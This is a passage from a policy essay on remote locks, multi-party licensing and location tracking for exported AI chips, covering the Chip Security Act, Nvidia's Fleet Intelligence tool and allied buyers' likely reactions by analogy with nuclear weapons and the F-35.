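This is the most attractive fallback, but also one of the hardest to build. The authorities could not reliably force owners to update the baseline rules, so a loophole might last as long as the chip. A model that looked safe when approved might also turn out to be dangerous.

### Five signatures

Requiring several parties to sign each licence guards against one corrupt or careless official, but it also creates more ways for a signature to go missing. As an illustration, suppose there are five parties. Each is reachable 99 percent of the time, each wrongly approves a forbidden run 1 percent of the time, and all these failures are independent. If a licence needs all five signatures, permitted work gets its licence with probability

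0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, or 95.1 percent.

A forbidden run gets one with probability

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion.

If any three signatures are enough, permitted work stops only when at least three parties are out of reach. The chance of that is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

so the licence arrives about 99.999 percent of the time. Because the example uses 1 percent for both kinds of failure, the same sum gives the chance that at least three parties wrongly approve, about 1 in 100,000.

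| Signatures needed | Chance that permitted work stops | Chance that a forbidden run gets approval |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |
| Any two | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Any three | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Any four | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| All five | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |

With weekly renewals, a chip that needed all five signatures would miss two or three renewals a year, while one that needed any three of the five would miss one about every 2,000 years. Requiring only three would make wrongful approval about 100,000 times more likely, but it would still be rare.

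These results no longer hold if the parties share a weakness. Suppose all five keep their keys in the same signing system, and an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking it over and forging every signature. The chance of wrongful approval is then about 1 in 1,000 whether the rule requires three signatures or five. If the system is also out of service 1 percent of the time, the three-signature rule works only 99 percent of the time, and the five-signature rule 94.1 percent.

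Separate signing systems would still leave some shared weaknesses. Petrie suggests having several regulators sign each licence, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, in case one of their keys leaks. But the chip also accepts firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Someone who stole the manufacturer's key could install a version that never checked for a licence, and the number of regulators would make no difference. The regulators' judgements may not be independent either. If five governments rely on the same safety test and the test is wrong, all five may approve the same dangerous run.

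### What owners would do about a lock they distrust

The Strategic Air Command expected a lock to get in its way, so it left its missile crews able to open it without an outside code. Petrie expects some chip owners to prepare differently, by stockpiling licences so that they can keep working if approvals stop. A regulator could require owners to prove they had used their old licences before it issued more. But this would shrink a hospital's reserve against a network failure as well as a developer's reserve against a halt, because both are stocks of unused licences.

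Owners could also avoid the locks by keeping older chips, buying smuggled ones or renting capacity abroad. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months. The US Department of Justice had broken it up by December 2025. Those smugglers were evading export controls, not a lock, but a lock that repeatedly stopped legitimate work would give honest firms a reason to buy smuggled chips. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push activity to places where regulators can't see it.

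The authority might weaken the lock too. Petrie thinks that chip manufacturers should not decide on licences, because they would want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one. A public regulator would come under similar pressure after the lock first shut down a hospital's systems by mistake, and might start renewing every licence automatically. Each mistaken shutdown therefore makes the regulator more likely to approve a licence it should refuse.

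Limiting the scope of a lock would reduce these incentives. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing, controlling chips in advance only where the risk justifies it, and periodically reviewing the list of controlled technologies. Fewer people would then have a reason to evade the lock, and the regulator would have fewer essential services to worry about.

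### The power to refuse

In the five-party example, a signature is missing by accident, but a party might also refuse to sign on purpose. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop the chips indefinitely and demand something for its signature, perhaps a trade concession unrelated to AI. Ansari considers this leverage the main objection to remote disablement and expects many states to find it unacceptable.

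Changing the number of required signatures redistributes this power but does not remove it. If any *k* of *n* parties can permit the work, any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop it by refusing. For example, if three of five parties must sign, any three can block the work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests accepting a licence from any one of several major states as a protection against abuse, since the states could then disable someone's chips only if all of them refused. But each state could then license forbidden work on its own, as in the first row of the table.

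For chips that enforce shared rules, the same proposal has a better idea, which is to require different numbers of signatures for different decisions. Every approver would have to sign a change to the rules, but a majority could extend the current rules when they expired, so one state could not shut down all the chips by withholding its signature. This matters most if a state has secretly defeated the locks on its own chips, because if extensions needed every signature, it could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign.

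The threshold for an extension still has to be set carefully. If one or two signatures were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If there were only three approvers, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

Some of this veto power may be desirable. A state that is falling behind in AI could use a veto to bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology. Without a veto, it might be tempted to use its military strength while it still had the advantage. A restraint agreement also works only if somebody can refuse permission.

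The objection is therefore stronger against a veto over all computing than against one that covers only new frontier training. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a veto more workable if chips for AI research are separate from chips that run finished models, so that a refusal would not interrupt essential services. That separation would be hard to enforce, because finished models can do AI research. A state could run AI research assistants in its exempt data centres and keep improving its algorithms while its rivals withheld approval for the next big training run.

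## The Chip Security Act and whether buyers will accept American-controlled chips

The Chip Security Act, the main bill in Congress on controlling AI chips after export, would require exporters to show that chips sold abroad have not been diverted to China or another country under an American arms embargo. It would not lock the chips, and it is a much weaker control than an operating licence. But buyers would still have to accept chips that the American government follows after the sale, so their reaction is some guide to how they would respond to a lock.

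### What the bill requires

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill's main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of it becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce must ensure that every covered chip sent abroad has a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably reveal illegal diversion.

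Despite the name, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a revised text as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists the methods that would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certification that all the chips are accounted for, by an American company that controls them or another body the Secretary trusts;
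- location signals between the chip and a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that the Secretary thinks can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary could require different methods for different regions and companies, so a trusted ally might only have to file paperwork, while a reseller in a smuggling hub might have to install tracking. The rules would cover only chips that are meant for data centres and located outside the United States.

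The deadlines have grown since the first version of May 2025.

| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Exporters must report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, if the Secretary wants it |
| First assessment of better mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Requiring the better mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

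If the June text became law at the end of December 2026, the Secretary would recommend mechanisms to Congress by July 2027, propose rules by September and bring them into force by December. Better mechanisms might not be required until late 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks this is dangerously slow and wants the Commerce Department to move well ahead of the deadlines.

The June text is also less strict than the committee's March text, which applied the requirement "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text applies it only as far as it agrees with the Secretary's recommendations, which must take account of cost and technical feasibility.

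The bill still had the clause about kill switches in June. Under that clause, nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop or limit a chip outside an approved area. Under another clause, the bill does not mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

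Buyers have less protection than it seems, because although the bill does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, it does not clearly forbid requiring one and leaves the Secretary's other export powers unchanged. The later assessments must also examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, which is what PALs do for weapons. A future Secretary who wanted to require a lock would face a legal fight but would have grounds to argue that the law allows it.

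### Where the bill stands

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other measures try to attach them to it. In July 2026, the Senate's defence bill was set to include the Chip Security Act and two related measures, according to a news report on Senator Jim Banks' website (*Tech*, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The two chambers then had to negotiate a common text.

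Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the measures. As of December 4, Congress had not released the negotiated text, so it was unclear whether it still contained the kill-switch clause.

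The Chip Security Act is likely, but not certain, to be included in the defence bill. In 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a different chip measure from that year's bill.

The two related bills would also affect buyers. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the machines they sell to Chinese chip factories, and would give them 150 days to change their rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three bills, said at a hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

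### Smuggling and location verification

The Act's sponsors base their case on smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Nobody knows the true number, because researchers have to guess how much smuggling went undetected. The more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed give only a minimum.

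Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise and two colleagues examined five ways to verify a chip's location: in-person inspections, postal inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and a form of geolocation that times signals to and from the chip met all four criteria.

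The timing method depends on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply after 2 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least

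2 × 2,500 ÷ 200 = 25 milliseconds

to reply over fibre. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. To fake a location near the server, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key or find a flaw in its software.

At best, the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles, according to CSET figures in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to distinguish between neighboring warehouses. The method also can't show who is using the chip. It would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia over the internet, because the chip would still be where the exporter said it would be.

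CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one, signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as in-person inspections. They still want inspections as a supplement, because somebody has to visit when a chip stops responding. Rehman adds that "periodic" audits would be easy to cheat if the owner knew the dates and could borrow chips or hide evidence before the auditors came. Nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice for this reason.

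Feldgoise expects tracking to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. A lock would raise the cost of smuggling further by making stolen chips useless, but it would also give honest buyers much more to fear than tracking would.

### Nvidia in public and in private

China raised that fear first. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and said that the technology for locating and remotely shutting down Nvidia's chips was already mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips,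 so it had a commercial reason to raise doubts about American ones.

Nvidia responded within a week with a statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It argued that any hidden control would give hackers a way in. This is a good argument against a secret or badly protected mechanism, but a weaker one against a published design that relies on secret keys.

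Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia had privately told him that the tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 report in MIT Technology Review. Foster wants the bill to pass, and this is only his account of the conversation. It is also consistent with Nvidia's public statement, since a company can think tracking is feasible and still oppose a law that requires it, or object only to switches that stop the chip.

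Other firms also resisted. Rehman assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, lengthened the deadlines, but offers no evidence. The June text does accommodate the objections exporters would be expected to raise. It requires the Secretary to study costs, lost performance and new security weaknesses. It also lets the Secretary waive the requirements if they unduly burden American companies and enough competing foreign chips are on sale without them. Before using the waiver, the Secretary would have to show that other export powers had failed to solve the problem and give Congress 30 days' notice.

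On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement. "Neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence to prove where their chips are. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start. In December 2025 it had described its fleet-management software, probably the same tool, as "opt-in". Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, notes that the records are used in Commerce Department audits and that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years.

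The timing suggests that Nvidia came out in favour of the bill more for political reasons than because it had changed its mind. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to testify in Congress. At the hearing, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, and Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and now said it was in favour.

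### What buyers get, and what else they could buy

China is a poor guide to how friendly buyers will behave. The controls are aimed at it, and the AI Overwatch Act would stop it from buying the best chips with or without trackers. In July 2026 it denounced the whole package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The buyers who would have to decide whether to accept tracked or locked chips are in places such as Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

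The nuclear cases offer two models: West Germany, which accepted American bombs, and France, which refused to have them on its soil.

| Buyer or host | What it gets | Its alternative | What it can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Protection and standing in NATO | None that its neighbours would tolerate | Use of the bombs on its own aircraft |
| France, for weapons on French soil | An offer of American weapons, with a veto over their use | Its own bomb, from 1960 | Nothing outside France |
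| Ally with tracked chips | Computing power, perhaps under easier export rules | Few comparable chips that are not American or Chinese | Nothing in the American rules, but its chips keep running |
| Ally with chips under an American licence | The same | The same | Nothing, and its chips stop if Washington refuses |

An ally gives up little by accepting tracking. The June text asks the Secretary to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, so a country that Washington only partly trusts might be able to buy more. West Germany made a similar exchange when it accepted American custody of nuclear warheads and got modern equipment and training.

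The alternatives are also few, as they were for West Germany. American companies design most of the AI chips sold outside China. A European government that rejected them would have to buy Chinese chips, which raise the same worry about a different government, or wait years for European ones. Allies do have some leverage, because most of the chips are made outside the United States, in factories that depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands could in principle refuse to supply the machines, much as Italy could refuse to fly American bombs. But that would hurt the country's most valuable company, and the MATCH Act is an attempt to direct Dutch exports from Washington. Faisal reports that American negotiators softened one part of the act, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned from doing so.

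The largest difference from West Germany is that a veto is less useful to a chip buyer. West Germany's veto mattered because using the bombs might have started a war on its territory. A chip buyer has little need to prevent Washington from using its chips, since it can unplug them. It needs a way to stop Washington from switching them off, which a second key does not provide. Only a rule allowing another party to renew the licence would help.

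Even without locks on chips, the US government can already restrict how foreign owners use them. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that overseas data centres would need an American licence to rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) gives the limit as 12 million points of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres already above it have until February 17, 2027, to comply. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Malaysia and Singapore are particularly affected.

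The seller also has power, because few buyers can refuse its terms while chips are scarce. Faisal relays a report in The Information that Nvidia makes neoclouds provide customer lists before it allocates any chips, and can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to become official partners.

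Access to American models is even easier to cut off, because they usually run on computers that the developer controls. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. A foreign company that had built a product on either model would have lost access to it for nearly three weeks, and its government had no part in the decision. An ally that owns its chips can at least run another model on them, but a licence for the chips themselves would take away that fallback.

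Most friendly buyers will probably accept tracking. Like West Germany, they have few alternatives, and the burden is small. If Washington could lock the chips, buyers would have more reason to behave like France, which accepted some American warheads while it built its own force. They would keep buying American chips and start financing alternatives. They could also reconsider often, because chips fall behind the frontier within about four years, whereas a host country's bunkers and aircraft lasted for decades.

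### The F-35 and the kill switch nobody has found

European air forces already depend on an American-made fighter, the F-35. In March 2025, after the Trump administration briefly suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, politicians and commentators in Europe asked whether Washington could also switch off the F-35s it had sold to its allies.

The F-35 Joint Program Office, the Pentagon body that runs the programme, denied that the aircraft had a kill switch. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said it was not remote-controlled. No public evidence contradicts either statement.

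The denials resolved only part of the worry, because most F-35 operators rely on the United States for software updates, spare parts and the data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. If Washington withheld these, the jets would still fly at first, but they would gradually become harder to maintain and easier to shoot down. An allied government might have weeks or months to negotiate or adapt, compared with one week if its chips ran on seven-day licences.

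The episode also shows how hard it is to prove that a control does not exist. An air force can inspect the aircraft it has bought, but it cannot easily rule out a control hidden in millions of lines of software. Nvidia has the same difficulty when it tells Chinese customers that its chips contain no hidden controls. Tracking software makes that denial less convincing, because a buyer who knows that a chip sends data to an American server may wonder what commands the server can send back.

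Buyers' decisions have depended partly on their alternatives. Britain chose the F-35A for its NATO nuclear role a few months after the scare. Spain, which helps build the rival Eurofighter, dropped the F-35 that August. Both decisions fit the pattern of the nuclear cases, but two decisions are not much evidence, and Spain also had industrial reasons.

### The Pentagon as a buyer

The American government has itself objected to depending on a supplier that keeps some control over its product. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

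The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing in October, and the majority's ruling still stood in mid-November.

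The case concerned software and a dispute over contract terms, so it sets no precedent for chips. But the Pentagon's argument resembles de Gaulle's. A supplier that can change or restrict a system may do so when the buyer needs it most, even if it has no intention of doing so now. An allied defence ministry could cite the American government's own argument when refusing a chip with an American lock.

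A European ministry that ran its systems on licensed chips would have a stronger case than the Pentagon had. The Pentagon was dealing with a domestic company, which the American government can regulate, and it could turn to other American developers. The ministry would depend on a foreign government, which it could not regulate and would find much harder to replace.
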